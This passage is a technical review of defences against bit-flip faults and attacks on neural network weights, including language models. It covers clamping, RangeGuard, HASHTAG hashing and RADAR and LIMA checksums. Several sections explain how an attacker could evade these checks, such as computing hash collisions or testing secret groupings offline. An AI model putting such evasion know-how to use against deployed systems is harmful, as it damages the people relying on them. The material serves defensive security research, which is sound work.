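| Llama-3.1-8B | around 10^(−10) | up to 10^(−7) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | around 10^(−10) | up to 10^(−6) |

At a bit error rate of 10^(−7), almost 13,000 of Llama-3.1-8B's weight bits are wrong at once, far more than the one or two flips per answer in the FT2 tests. However, current servers already have some memory protection, so the "no protection" column does not represent them. In a separate test, simulated HBM3 protection could rarely correct 32-bit faults but detected more than 99.99% of them. RangeGuard's main benefit over such hardware would be to let the job continue instead of stopping.

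The circuits are small. For bfloat16, the encoder and decoder together take 11,100 square micrometres in the finer version and 5,000 in the coarser one, assuming a 28-nanometre process. The finer pair has about 87,600 transistors, compared with 208 billion in an NVIDIA Blackwell GPU. A real GPU would need several pairs, and supporting more number formats would add to the area. Reading memory takes one extra clock cycle, which in a simulation slowed 11 general GPU programs, none of them a language model, by 0.008% on average.

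Unlike a software clamp, RangeGuard requires a changed memory controller, so operators cannot add it to the GPUs they already own. The operating system also has to mark which memory regions hold which kind of number, because program code and other data that must stay exact still need conventional ECC. RangeGuard does not correct arithmetic faults. If a multiplier produces a wrong activation, the controller computes the label from the wrong value and protects that value. Ko and colleagues did not test RangeGuard against deliberate attacks or compare it with clamping.

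## Does clamping stop a deliberate bit-flip attack?

Clamping mostly does not stop a deliberate bit-flip attack. In the most direct test of Ranger against such an attack, the attack succeeded just as often with the clamps as without them. That test used 8-bit integer networks, which already limit activations. In floating-point networks, limiting activations greatly reduces the number of harmful flips but still leaves an attacker millions to choose from.

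Chen and colleagues never claimed that Ranger stops deliberate attacks. They designed it for single random faults and relied on ECC to protect memory. An attacker who changes stored parameters can choose which bits to flip, flip several of them, and leave the changes in place for every later input.

### A direct test on integer networks

Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) tested Ranger against their own attack, CoarseHammer, in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*. CoarseHammer targets the few parameters that a quantized network keeps in high precision. In convolutional networks these are mainly the biases, which many systems store as 32-bit integers even when the weights have only 8 bits. Flipping almost any bit in these parameters tends to do damage, so the attack does not need to hit particular bits.

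The team used six quantized convolutional networks. Four classify small photographs, one checks whether a picture contains a person, and one recognizes spoken commands. In each simulated run, they flipped up to 32 randomly chosen bits in the high-precision parameters and measured accuracy on 1,000 examples. A run counted as a success for the attacker if accuracy fell to chance, the score a model would get by always giving the most common answer. They did 1,000 runs per network, then added Ranger's limits and repeated the runs with the same flips.

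They also tried a stricter defence, with a separate limit for each channel on the output of every operation up to the final scores.

| Defence | Attack success on ResNet50 | Attack success on the other five networks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8% | At least 89.8% |
| Ranger | 89.8% | Unchanged |
| Per-channel limits on every operation | 66.5% | 96.8% to 100% |

The per-channel limits made a clear difference only to ResNet50, and Abumandour and colleagues do not explain why. ResNet50 was already the hardest of the six networks to break, needing a median of 14 flips in successful runs, so slightly reducing the damage per flip may have kept more runs above chance until the 32 flips ran out.

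The 66.5% figure probably overstates the protection, since an attack counts as failed if the network ends slightly above chance, even though such a network is useless. The team also reused bit flips chosen without regard to the clamps, so the attack was not designed to get around them. However, the simulation favoured the attacker by assuming that every chosen flip took place. The team later carried out the attack on a real computer, where it reduced the median accuracy of four convolutional networks to roughly chance and that of ResNet50 from 96.1% to 21.6%. They tested the clamps only in simulation.

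### Why clamping holds the error in place

Ranger changed nothing because the networks were already clamping their activations. In integer-only inference, each layer's output has to fit into 8 bits, so the program clamps values to a range that the developer has calibrated on sample inputs. In 91% of the activation layers, Ranger's limits were exactly the ends of that range, so clamping a second time had no effect.

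This also undermines Chen and colleagues' argument that Ranger should work on 8-bit networks because quantized 8-bit numbers cover a range comparable to that of ordinary 16-bit numbers. Even if the range is that wide, normal activations already fill it.

The existing clamp does not stop the attack either, and the way a network stores its biases explains why. A layer multiplies 8-bit weights by 8-bit activations and adds the products in a 32-bit total. It adds the bias directly to that total, so the bias has to use the same units, whose size (the scale) is the weight step multiplied by the activation step. Flipping bit k of the bias, counting from zero, therefore shifts the total by

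scale × 2^k

In an example with invented numbers, the weight step is 0.01 and the activation step is 0.05, so the scale is 0.0005 and a bias of 0.4 is stored as 800. Flipping bit 20, which is worth 1,048,576, adds about 524 to the bias. If the layer's healthy totals stay in or near the range from 0 to 6, the flip raises every total in that channel above 500, and a clamp with a limit of 6 reduces them all to 6.

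The channel's output is then 6 at every position, whatever the picture shows. On a 32 × 32 grid, that is 1,024 wrong values, and they recur with every input until something overwrites the bias. A transient fault in the same layer might change one of the channel's 1,024 values for one picture. Ranger clamps that value to 6 and relies on the 1,023 correct ones to outweigh it, but a corrupted bias leaves the channel with no correct values.

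A flip can also lower the total. If the bias were −0.4, its high bits would all be ones in two's complement, and flipping bit 20 would subtract about 524. ReLU would then return zero everywhere in the channel. Zero is a normal activation, so no limit would exclude it.

In this example, a flip in any of the top 18 of the 32 bits would shift the total by more than the range from 0 to 6, which helps explain why the attacker can accept almost any flip. When Abumandour and colleagues flipped one random bit in the high-precision parameters of ResNet18, the median loss of accuracy was 75 percentage points, and more than half of the network's activations changed by over 10%. For a random flip in its 8-bit parameters, the median loss was zero.

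The 8-bit parameters hold at least 90% of the parameter bits in all six networks, so random flips mostly land where they do little harm. After 64 such flips, median accuracy had hardly changed in five of the six networks. This is consistent with earlier findings that quantized networks tolerate random flips, but those findings do not apply to an attacker who targets the biases. Quantizing the weights further does not help, since the biases stay at 32 bits. With 4-bit weights and activations, the attack still succeeded in 98.7% of runs on ResNet8 and 94.6% on ResNet18.

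Zeroing might do better than clamping if the program checked the total before converting it to 8 bits. At that point the corrupted total is above 500 and obviously wrong, so the program could zero the channel and let the others compensate. After the conversion, a corrupted 6 looks exactly like a correct 6. This is a conjecture, because the published test covers only clamping. Even if zeroing worked, it would do nothing about flips that silence a channel, and an attacker could make the check silence many channels at once.

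Repeating the inference does not help either, because the second run reads the same corrupted bias. The same study found this when it tested a checker model, which flagged nearly every input but could not restore the answers. A hash could reveal the changed bias only if it covers the biases as well as the weights.

### Harm inside the normal range

An attacker can also damage a network without pushing any activation to its limit. *SANAI* (2026) notes that flipping the sign bit of an 8-bit weight moves the weight by half its range. This can make a unit respond to the wrong inputs with values of a normal size.

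Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a unit detects edges by comparing two neighbouring pixels, with weights of 0.5 and −0.5. On a flat patch where both inputs are 3, the result is 0. On an edge where the inputs are 4 and 0, it is 2. With a step of 0.005, the second weight is stored as −100. Flipping its sign bit adds 128, which gives 28, or a weight of 0.14. The edge still gives 2, but the flat patch now gives 1.92. The unit's output is now typical of an edge almost everywhere, but it never comes near a limit of 6.

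In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) found that a single well-chosen sign flip removed 99.4% of an 8-bit ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet. Yet many of the 48 image classifiers they studied kept most of their accuracy after as many as 100,000 random sign flips. In floating point, a sign flip does not change a weight's size, so a check on weight size would miss it. Galil and colleagues did not test activation clamping, and some of their flips may well have pushed later activations out of range. But clamping those outliers would still leave the damaged unit detecting edges everywhere.

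A deliberate fault can also stay in range when it is transient. *DeepLaser* (2018) describes an attack on a small network running on a microcontroller, in which a single fault during the calculation of tanh reversed the sign of the result. If the correct result is 0.8, the faulty one is −0.8, and both are within tanh's normal range.

### Where limits have helped

The CoarseHammer result applies to networks that use integers throughout. Many earlier studies of bit-flip attacks used networks that store parameters as integers but convert them back to floating point for the calculations, an arrangement that *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) describes. Activations in such a network have no built-in 8-bit ceiling, so Ranger's limits would not duplicate an existing clamp.

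The best evidence that clamping helps comes from fully floating-point networks. In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong and colleagues found that capping activations at each layer's normal maximum reduced the share of parameters that a single bit flip could exploit from over 40% to 5.3% in AlexNet and 12.1% in VGG16.

Clamping helps less against an attacker who can choose which bits flip. Hong and colleagues simulated an attacker who could not, and who seriously damaged an undefended VGG16 in an average of 15.6 out of 25 attempts. Clamping the activations should make such an attacker succeed less often, since a random flip would be about a third as likely to hit a vulnerable parameter. But an attacker who knows the weights needs only one vulnerable parameter, and about 3 million of AlexNet's 61 million parameters would still be vulnerable, as would nearly 17 million in VGG16. Hong and colleagues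 likewise concluded that an attacker could still do damage, though less often.

Capping with ReLU6 left the last layer exposed because that layer uses softmax instead of ReLU. Ranger also leaves out the last layer, which is reasonable for random faults but gives an attacker an obvious target.

In their small digit classifier with parameters quantized to 8 bits in every layer, no single flip caused serious damage, whereas in the floating-point version a single flip could do so in 49% of parameters. The 8-bit result differs from the CoarseHammer study's, probably because this network had no 32-bit biases to attack. They also tested only single flips, while the gradient-guided attack by Rakin and colleagues combines several and worked on networks with 4-, 6- and 8-bit weights.

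Restricting the range much more severely gives the strongest resistance to that attack. In a comparison of defences, *DNN-Defender* (2023) reports that a network whose weights and activations could each take only two values needed more than 1,000 flips before its accuracy fell to chance, far more than the 8-bit networks described earlier. But this restriction is built in during training rather than added to a finished network as a clamp. It also limits the weights as well as the activations, so the result does not show how much the activation limits contributed. Abumandour and colleagues add that binary networks usually keep their biases and similar parameters in high precision, because binarizing them would reduce accuracy too much. CoarseHammer could still target those high-precision parameters.

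No one seems to have tested Ranger's clamps directly against the gradient-guided attack yet. A fair test would let the attacker search for flips in the clamped network. *DNN-Defender*, whose own defence moves data around in memory, distinguishes between attackers who know about the defence and those who don't. An unaware attacker fails because the chosen flips don't fit the protected system, while an informed one adapts the search. With clamps in place, the search would probably favour flips that keep activations within the limits over flips that cause huge outliers.

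### Language models

In language models, the exposed high-precision parameters are mainly the normalization weights. After the model rescales a token's vector, each of these weights multiplies one position in it, so a corrupted weight affects that position in every token. Official files for Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 store them as 32-bit floating-point numbers even when the other weights have 8 bits or fewer. Abumandour and colleagues flipped up to 64 bits in the normalization weights and attention biases of four language models. In at least 81.5% of the runs on each model, accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell to the level of guessing, compared with at most 12.5% when they spread the flips over all parameters.

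They did not test range restriction on these models. Limits recorded before the attack might help, since a flip in the top exponent bit would produce values far outside them. But FT2 takes its limits from the first token of each answer, so if a corrupted weight is already in memory when the model generates that token, FT2 records the inflated values as normal and then doubles them.

The results of Galil and colleagues suggest how far even a perfect defence against outliers would get. They attacked three language models and measured accuracy on 50 maths problems:

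| Model | Exponent flips that reduced accuracy to zero | Fewest sign flips that removed at least 90% of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | 4 |
| Nemotron Nano 8B | 1 | 17 |

If clamping stopped every exponent flip, an attacker could switch to sign flips. This would take only a few more flips for the first two models but 17 times as many for Nemotron, which could matter when flips are hard to achieve.

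A related defence clamps the weights instead of the activations. *BitHydra* (2025) describes an attack that wastes computing time by making language models produce extremely long answers. Clamping each layer's weights to their original range partly helped on one model, a version of DeepSeek-R1. The share of answers that ran to the maximum length fell to 79%, but the average answer was still about 1,787 tokens long. Clamping weights, like clamping activations, misses changes that stay within the allowed range. *Impactful Bit-Flip Search on Full-precision Models* (2024) includes an attack that only flips bits when the resulting weights stay within the model's normal range, so clamping to that range would not undo any of its changes.

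## How does a hash of the weights reveal tampering?

A hash function condenses data of any length into a short value, and changing the data usually changes that value. HASHTAG uses this property to check a network's stored weights for changes while the network runs. It cannot correct a changed weight. It also cannot detect a transient fault in a calculation, because such a fault leaves the stored weights intact.

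### From preparation to alarm

In HASHTAG, which Javaheripi and Koushanfar presented at the design conference ICCAD in 2021, the developer prepares the signature once, from a trusted copy of the network:

1. Score each layer by how much damage an attacker could do there.
2. Choose the highest-scoring layers as checkpoint layers, as many as the time and memory budget allows.
3. For each checkpoint layer, choose a secret order in which to read the weights and compute an 8-bit hash.
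4. Store the hashes and the orders in on-chip SRAM, which Rowhammer cannot reach.

Three more steps follow during every inference:

5. The program hashes the checkpoint layers again while the network processes the input.
6. It compares the new hashes with the stored ones.
7. If any hash differs, it raises an alarm, and the user removes the deployed model and reloads clean weights from a trusted source.

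A hash mismatch shows which layer has changed but not which weight. Reloading the weights repairs the model, but an attacker who still has access to the machine can flip the bits again.

Javaheripi and Koushanfar argue that the secrets would be fairly safe even without SRAM, because they take up less than 5 kilobytes and such a small area is hard to hit with Rowhammer. Flipping a bit in a stored hash would only cause a false alarm. An attacker would gain more from reading the secret order, as explained below.

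The signature covers the weights but not the program that uses and checks them. *BITSHIELD* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that bit-flip attacks also work against networks compiled into standalone programs. In such a program, a flip in the instructions that compare the hashes might disable the check.

### The Pearson hash

HASHTAG uses a hash that Pearson (1990), in *Fast Hashing of Variable-Length Text Strings*, designed for small processors. It reads the data one byte at a time, and an 8-bit weight fills exactly one byte. If x_n is the nth weight and h_n is the hash after n weights, then

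h_n = T(h_(n−1) XOR x_n)

XOR compares two binary numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The table T contains every number from 0 to 255 exactly once, in random order. Processing each weight takes one XOR and one table lookup, and the result after the last weight is the layer's hash.

A 2-bit version is small enough to work through by hand. Let T = [2, 0, 3, 1], so that T(0) = 2, T(1) = 0, T(2) = 3 and T(3) = 1, and let the hash start at 0.

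| Weights | After the first | After the second | Final hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2 (original) | T(0 XOR 1) = T(1) = 0 | T(0 XOR 3) = T(3) = 1 | T(1 XOR 2) = T(3) = 1 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 0 | T(0 XOR 1) = T(1) = 0 | T(0 XOR 2) = T(2) = 3 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 0 | 0 | T(0 XOR 3) = T(3) = 1 |

Changing the second weight from 3 to 1 changes the hash from 1 to 3, so the program raises an alarm. If the third weight also changes from 2 to 3, the hash returns to 1. This is a collision, and the program would accept the altered weights.

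The random table is essential. Pearson points out that with T(i) = i, the hash would be a plain XOR of all the bytes, and their order would make no difference. Flipping the sign bits of any two weights would then always leave the hash unchanged.

Each step of the hash needs the result of the previous one, so a processor cannot easily split the hash of one layer among several cores. A follow-up paper, *AccHashtag* (Javaheripi, Chang and Koushanfar, 2022), presents a dedicated hashing circuit for FPGAs, which are reconfigurable chips. The circuit computes the hashes in parallel with inference.

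### One changed weight always changes the hash

Suppose an attacker changes only the mth weight in a layer. The hash up to that point, h_(m−1), is the same as before, so XORing it with a different weight gives a different number. Because T contains each number only once, it maps this different number to a different output, so h_m must change.

The next weight is unaltered, so XORing it with the two different hashes gives two different numbers, and T maps those to different hashes. The same happens at every later weight, so the final hash must differ from the stored one.

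Pearson gave this proof in his original paper. In *The universality of iterated hashing over variable-length strings*, Lemire (2010) proved the same result for every hash whose steps keep different inputs apart in this way. The result holds no matter how many bits the attacker flips within the weight.

By the same reasoning, the check could work for other number formats, although Javaheripi and Koushanfar tested it only on quantized weights. A bfloat16 weight fills two bytes and a 32-bit bias fills four. A single bit flip changes only one of those bytes, so the hash would always detect it if the program included all of them in the hash. Covering biases would be useful because the CoarseHammer attack in the previous section targets them.

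### Several changed weights can cancel out

With two changed weights, the first change makes the hash differ from its original course, and the second may bring it back. Let h be the original hash just before the second altered weight, h′ the hash after tampering, x the original weight and x′ the altered one. The final hash stays the same only if

h XOR x = h′ XOR x′

For any given h, h′ and x, exactly one value of x′ satisfies this equation. If the altered weight is equally likely to be any of the 256 possible values, the attack goes undetected with probability 1/256, or about 0.4%.

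The estimate of about 0.4% still holds for a real attacker, who does not choose values at random, as long as the table is random and the attacker cannot predict the hashes. In the gradient-guided attack, most flips change the sign bit, which is worth 128, so x and x′ differ only in that bit. The equation then holds only if h and h′ also differ in exactly that bit. Since h and h′ cannot be equal, there are 255 possible differences between them. If a random table makes these equally likely, the probability of a miss is 1/255.

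Changing more weights hardly alters the probability of a collision. The last altered weight makes the two hash sequences match with a probability of about 1 in 255 if they differed before it, and makes them differ if they already matched. Javaheripi and Koushanfar checked this by hashing a stream of 1,000 values and changing between 2 and 16 of them at random. In every case, the share of collisions approached 0.004.

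For a whole network, they give the expression

(1/256)^l

where l is the number of hashed layers in which the attacker has changed more than one weight. They call it a lower bound on detection, but it is the probability of a miss, because all l hashes have to collide for the attack to go unnoticed. The probability of detection is therefore about 1 − (1/256)^l. With one such layer, about one attack in 256 would go undetected. With two it would be one in 65,536, and with three about one in 17 million, provided the collisions are independent. A hashed layer with exactly one changed weight makes detection certain. If all the changes are in layers that the program does not hash, detection is impossible.

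The 1/256 collision probability is an estimate, not a proven worst case. Lemire writes that, to his knowledge, the exact collision guarantee of Pearson hashing was still unknown. For the 2-bit version and strings of up to four characters, he gives a limit of 5/6 on the collision probability, far above the 1/4 of an ideal random hash. That limit also covers pairs of strings with different lengths, which do not arise here because flipping bits never changes the number of weights. In practice, the 8-bit hash behaves much like a random one. When Pearson hashed 26,662 dictionary words, they spread over the 256 values about as evenly as chance would predict.

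Repeating the check does not reveal a collision, because the altered weights stay in memory and hashing them with the same table and order gives the same matching value on every inference. The user could choose a new order from time to time and compute a new signature, which would probably expose the change. The new signature must be computed from the trusted copy, because one computed from the tampered weights in DRAM would match them.

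Repeating the Pearson hash with a variation and joining the two results gives a longer, 16-bit hash, which should reduce the probability of a miss to about one in 65,000. Javaheripi and Koushanfar considered 8 bits enough for the attack they tested.

### Why the order of the weights is secret

An attacker who knew the table and the order could calculate a collision instead of relying on chance. After flipping the sign bit of an important weight, the attacker could compute h and h′ at every later position and look for a weight whose change would cancel the difference.

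An attacker would often need only one more flip to restore the hash. At roughly one position in 255, h and h′ differ only in the lowest bit, so flipping the lowest bit of the weight there restores the hash. That flip changes the weight by a single step and does not undo the damage to the network. A convolutional layer with 3 × 3 blocks, 64 input channels and 64 output channels has 36,864 weights. If the important weight is halfway through the order, about 70 later weights would be suitable. Rowhammer cannot flip every memory cell, but it would only have to flip the lowest bit of one of these weights.

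HASHTAG therefore hides the order in which it reads the weights. Javaheripi and Koushanfar argue that without this order, even the hash tables would not help an attacker. Their example order runs through the output channels first. But a convolutional layer's weights have only four dimensions (height, width, input channel and output channel), so there are just 24 ways to choose which dimension varies fastest, second fastest and so on. An attacker who guessed among them would be right about 4% of the time, ten times as often as an unplanned pair of changes would collide. A thoroughly shuffled order would be much harder to guess, but the program would take longer to read weights scattered across memory.

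Pearson adapted the hash from a cryptographic authentication code, but it is not one itself. An authentication code combines the data with a secret key to produce a short tag. It is designed to stop anyone without the key from finding the right tag for altered data, even after seeing many examples of data with their correct tags. The tag must also be long enough to make guessing impractical. With a 128-bit tag, a random guess has about a 1 in 3 × 10^38 chance of being right.

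An 8-bit hash cannot offer this. An attacker who could keep trying pairs of bit flips in the same layer would find an undetected pair after about 255 attempts on average, and that pair would keep working until the user changed the order or the table. The failed attempts would set off many alarms to warn the operator, but the attacker could continue if the system responded to each alarm by silently reloading the weights. The secret order acts somewhat like a key, but no proof shows how hard it is to work out from the pattern of alarms.

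### How HASHTAG ranks the layers

The gradient-guided attack repeatedly targets the same few layers, so HASHTAG hashes only the layers an attacker is most likely to choose. It finds these layers by estimating how much the network's loss (its error on a set of examples) would change if a parameter changed sign.

Testing every weight separately would take one run of the network per weight. A first-order estimate is much faster. It multiplies the change in a weight by the gradient dL/dp. Changing p to −p is a change of −2p, so

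L(−p) ≈ L(p) − 2p × dL/dp

The loss therefore changes by about 2p × dL/dp. HASHTAG squares this and drops the constant factor of 4, which does not affect the ranking:

S(p) ∝ (p × dL/dp)²

One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to obtain gradients, gives dL/dp for every weight at once.

A layer's score is the average sensitivity of its five most sensitive weights. Javaheripi and Koushanfar chose five because the attack flipped, on average, no more than about five weights in any one layer. Averaging over the whole layer would hide a few critical weights among thousands of unimportant ones.

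The HASHTAG paper computes the scores from 20 training examples per class, or 200 images for CIFAR-10 and 20,000 for ImageNet. It describes the method as needing no labelled data, but its formula uses the loss, which it defines using labelled examples. A user without labels could probably use the network's own predictions instead.

The formula does not quite match the attack's flips. In an 8-bit network, flipping the sign bit moves the weight by 128 steps, whereas the formula changes p to −p. With the step of 0.005 used in the first section, the flip turns 0.025 into −0.615, a change of 0.64 rather than the 0.05 given by the formula. The difference is greatest for weights near zero, which the attack flips most often. *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) recorded 1,000 of the attack's flips in each of two networks, and at least 84% hit weights whose stored values were between −32 and 32.

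An invented example shows how this can reverse the ranking of two weights in the same layer, again with a step of 0.005:

| | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|
| Value p | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| Gradient dL/dp | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| HASHTAG's score, (p × dL/dp)² | 0.000036 | 0.000025 |
| First-order effect of flipping the sign bit | 0.013 | 0.32 |

HASHTAG ranks A above B, but flipping B's sign bit would have 25 times the estimated effect. A score based on the step size times the gradient would match the attack more closely. Squaring also discards the direction of the change, so a flip that would lower the loss scores as highly as one that would raise it. The attack recalculates its gradients after every flip, while HASHTAG uses only those of the undamaged network.

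However, the ranking only has to identify the right layers, and these errors may partly average out. Across 50 attacks on ResNet20, layers 1 and 7 had the highest scores and received the most bit flips. With scores from this formula and one to five checkpoint layers, HASHTAG detected every simulated attack on six networks.

Memory is a weak reason to leave layers out. Each checkpoint layer needs one byte for its hash, and a table takes 256 bytes. MobileNetV2 has 53 convolutional and fully connected layers, so hashing all of them with one shared table would take 309 bytes, less than the 1,285 bytes needed for five layers with separate tables. Sharing a table would make the hashes somewhat less independent, and hashing every layer would require the program to read every weight in the network.

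### RADAR's group checksums

RADAR covers every layer but uses a simpler calculation. Three of its designers, Rakin, He and Fan, had also devised the gradient-guided attack. They knew that the attack nearly always flips the top bit of a weight, so they built a check mainly for that bit.

RADAR divides each layer into groups of G weights and adds up each group. From the sum M, it keeps two bits:

S_A = floor(M / 256) mod 2

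S_B = floor(M / 128) mod 2

Here "floor" means rounding down, and "mod 2" gives 0 for an even number and 1 for an odd one. Flipping the top bit of one weight changes M by 128, which always changes S_B. Any odd number of top-bit flips in a group also changes S_B.

An even number of bit flips can escape detection. Suppose a group contains the weights 5, −20, 12 and 3. They add up to 0, so both signature bits are 0.

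| Top-bit flips | New weights | Sum | S_A, S_B | Detected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, −20, 12, 3 | 0 | 0, 0 | – |
| First weight | −123, −20, 12, 3 | −128 | 1, 1 | Yes |
| First and third | −123, −20, −116, 3 | −256 | 1, 0 | Yes |
| First and second | −123, 108, 12, 3 | 0 | 0, 0 | No |

Two flips in the same direction shift the sum by 256 and change S_A, but two in opposite directions cancel out and go undetected. Four flips in the same direction would also go undetected, because they shift the sum by 512, which changes neither bit.

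Li and colleagues added two measures to make such cancellations harder to arrange. A secret 16-bit key determines whether the program adds or subtracts each weight. The program also groups weights that are far apart in the layer, and the distance between them can stay secret, so an attacker cannot easily tell which weights share a group.

The key hides which pairs of flips will cancel, but it does not make cancellation rarer for flips chosen without regard to the defence. If the program subtracts one of two weights instead of adding it, flips in the same direction cancel instead of flips in opposite directions. With a random key, any two top-bit flips in one group therefore have about an even chance of cancelling. Spreading out each group's weights makes it less likely that two flips land in the same group.

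Unlike HASHTAG, RADAR can keep the network running after an attack. When a group's signature does not match, the program sets every weight in that group to zero. Most weights are close to zero, so losing a group usually does less harm than leaving one huge wrong weight. Ten bit flips cut the accuracy of ResNet-18 from 69.79% to 0.18%, and zeroing the damaged groups brought it back to 66.33% with groups of 128 weights, or 60.69% with groups of 512. A HASHTAG user has to reload the model, which restores full accuracy but interrupts the service.

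Smaller groups need more signatures. At two bits per group of 512 weights, the signatures for ResNet-18 take up 5.6 kilobytes. Those for a language model with 8 billion weights would take up about 4 megabytes, which is much harder to fit into protected on-chip memory.

### Checksum, hash and authentication code

The comparison below assumes that the attacker does not know the secret. It treats the authentication code as having a 128-bit tag.

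| | RADAR's checksum | HASHTAG's Pearson hash | Authentication code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data covered by one value | A group of weights | A layer | Whatever the designer chooses |
| Length | 2 bits | 8 bits | 128 bits |
| One sign-bit flip | Always detected | Always detected | Practically always detected |
| One flip in the lowest bit | Usually missed | Always detected | Practically always detected |
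| Two sign-bit flips under the same value | Missed about half the time | Missed about once in 255 times | Practically always detected |
| Secret | Key and grouping | Order of the weights | Key |

RADAR misses most flips in the lower bits because they seldom push the sum past a multiple of 128. A flip in the lowest bit does so about one time in 128, and a flip in the second-highest bit about half the time. Li and colleagues accept these misses because an attacker restricted to the second-highest bits needed about 30 flips to damage ResNet-20 as much as 10 top-bit flips did. A third signature bit, floor(M / 64) mod 2, also covers flips in the second-highest bit.

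Standard error-detecting codes would catch more of the changes that a two-bit signature misses. A cyclic redundancy check (CRC), a code widely used to detect transmission errors, can be designed to catch any two flips in a group. For 512 weights it needs 13 bits instead of two, and Li and colleagues rejected it because of the extra storage and computing time. A Hamming code of the same length can locate a single flipped bit, which would let the program restore the exact weight instead of zeroing the group. *DeepNcode* (2024), a later defence, uses Hamming codes and reports high detection rates for both deliberate and other bit flips. CRCs and ordinary Hamming codes use no secret key, so an attacker who knows the code can calculate changes that it will not detect.

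### Encoding the sensitive weights, or marking all of them

Liu, Wen and Wang presented an earlier detector in *Concurrent weight encoding-based detection for bit-flip attack on neural network accelerators* (2020), a year before HASHTAG. Javaheripi and Koushanfar call it WED. Like HASHTAG, WED relies on attacks concentrating in certain places, but it selects individual weights as well as layers, and it encodes only the sensitive weights. According to Javaheripi and Koushanfar, it finds these weights by the size of their gradients, then uses a trained classifier to decide whether someone has tampered with them.

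WED tries to distinguish attacks from random flips, which its designers regard as mostly harmless. HASHTAG raises the same alarm for both, so a particle strike that changes one weight in a checkpoint layer triggers it even if accuracy has not changed. This is probably safer for an operator who can reload the weights quickly, because reloading repairs both kinds of persistent fault. WED can avoid unnecessary reloads, but its classifier can mistake an untouched model for an attacked one. HASHTAG raises no such false alarms unless a fault disturbs the check itself, because an unchanged layer always gives the same hash.

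In *Safeguarding the Intelligence of Neural Networks with Built-in Light-weight Integrity MArks (LIMA)*, Hosseini, Liu and colleagues criticize an earlier detector that appears to be WED. They say it relies on the unrealistic assumption that random errors affect only the lower bits of a weight. In an 8-bit weight, one random flip in eight hits the top bit. They add that an attacker who knows about the defence can attack the layers it does not protect. This second objection applies equally to HASHTAG when it hashes only some layers.

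Their own method, LIMA, covers every layer and stores no signature. Before deployment, the developer adjusts some weights by one step so that the top two bits of each group's sum match its bottom two bits. For example, the weights 12, −3, 30 and 6 sum to 45, or 00101101 in binary, so the top bits are 00 and the bottom bits are 01. Lowering the last weight to 5 makes the sum 44, or 00101100, and the bits match. If an attacker then flips the top bit of the first weight, the sum becomes −84, or 10101100, and the top bits, now 10, no longer match the bottom bits. The network can calculate these sums with its ordinary convolution operations by processing a test input made of ones and zeros.

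Two opposite top-bit flips in one group cancel out, as in RADAR, so Hosseini and colleagues also keep the grouping secret. They count G × (W − 1) possible groupings for a layer of W weights divided into groups of G, or about 2.4 million for the layer of 36,864 weights mentioned earlier with groups of 64.

This secret is probably weaker than it looks, because the mark is in the weights and the attacker is assumed to know them. All the sums would match under the right grouping, but only about a quarter would match by chance under a wrong one. An attacker could test every grouping on an ordinary computer until all the sums match. RADAR and HASHTAG prevent this offline test by keeping the values that would confirm a guess in protected memory.

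## How well do weight hashes detect attacks, and what do they miss?

HASHTAG detected every attack in its inventors' tests and raised no false alarms, hashing one to five layers of each network. But the attacks did not try to avoid the hashed layers, and a weight hash cannot detect faults in activations, arithmetic or program code. Hashing also takes up a larger share of the running time in a language model than in an image classifier.

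### Fifty attacks on each of six networks

Javaheripi and Koushanfar tested six image classifiers with 8-bit weights. VGG11 and ResNet20 sort the small CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes, and the other four sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000. They ran the gradient-guided attack 50 times on each network, continuing each run until accuracy fell below random guessing. The table shows how many of the highest-scoring layers HASHTAG had to hash to flag all 50 attacked copies of each network.

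| Network | Layers with weights | Average flips per attack | Hashed layers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 11 | 90 | 1 |
| AlexNet | 8 | 25 | 1 |
| ResNet20 | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| ResNet18 | 21 | 8 | 2 |
| ResNet34 | 37 | 9 | 3 |
| MobileNetV2 | 53 | 3 | 5 |

The networks that broke after the fewest flips generally needed the most hashed layers. HASHTAG detects an attack if even one weight in a hashed layer has changed, so it is more likely to detect 90 flips spread over 11 layers than three flips spread over 53. With three hashed layers, it detected 96.2% of the attacks on MobileNetV2, or about 48 of 50.

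The team also varied the number of bits per weight in ResNet18 and ResNet20. HASHTAG detected every attack at every bit width when it hashed more than two layers.

The hashes detected all fifty attacks, but that result is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6%. The team also used the attack results to find the smallest number of layers that needed hashing, so a developer with a different network would have to simulate attacks on it or hash extra layers as a margin.

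### The comparison with WED and RADAR

Javaheripi and Koushanfar compared HASHTAG with the best results originally published for two earlier detectors, WED and RADAR. HASHTAG and WED check selected layers, while RADAR checks all of them.

| Network | Method | Detected | False alarms | Storage | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | WED | 96% of models | 12% | 47 KB | Not reported |
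| ResNet20 | RADAR | 97.5% of flips | 0% | 8.2 KB | 5.27% |
| ResNet20 | HASHTAG, 2 layers | 100% of models | 0% | 0.5 KB | 0.01% |
| ResNet20 | HASHTAG, 8 layers | 100% of flips | 0% | 2.1 KB | 0.03% |
| ResNet18 | RADAR | 96.2% of flips | 0% | 5.6 KB | 1.83% |
| ResNet18 | HASHTAG, 7 layers | 100% of flips | 0% | 1.8 KB | 0.01% |
| ResNet34 | WED | 100% of models | 4% | 302 KB | Not reported |
| ResNet34 | HASHTAG, 3 layers | 100% of models | 0% | 0.8 KB | Below 0.01% |
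| MobileNetV2 | WED | 100% of models | 6% | 26 KB | Not reported |
| MobileNetV2 | HASHTAG, 5 layers | 100% of models | 0% | 1.3 KB | Below 0.01% |

HASHTAG's clearest advantage over WED is that it raises no false alarms. WED wrongly flags about one in eight untouched ResNet20 models, and each false alarm could trigger an unnecessary reload.

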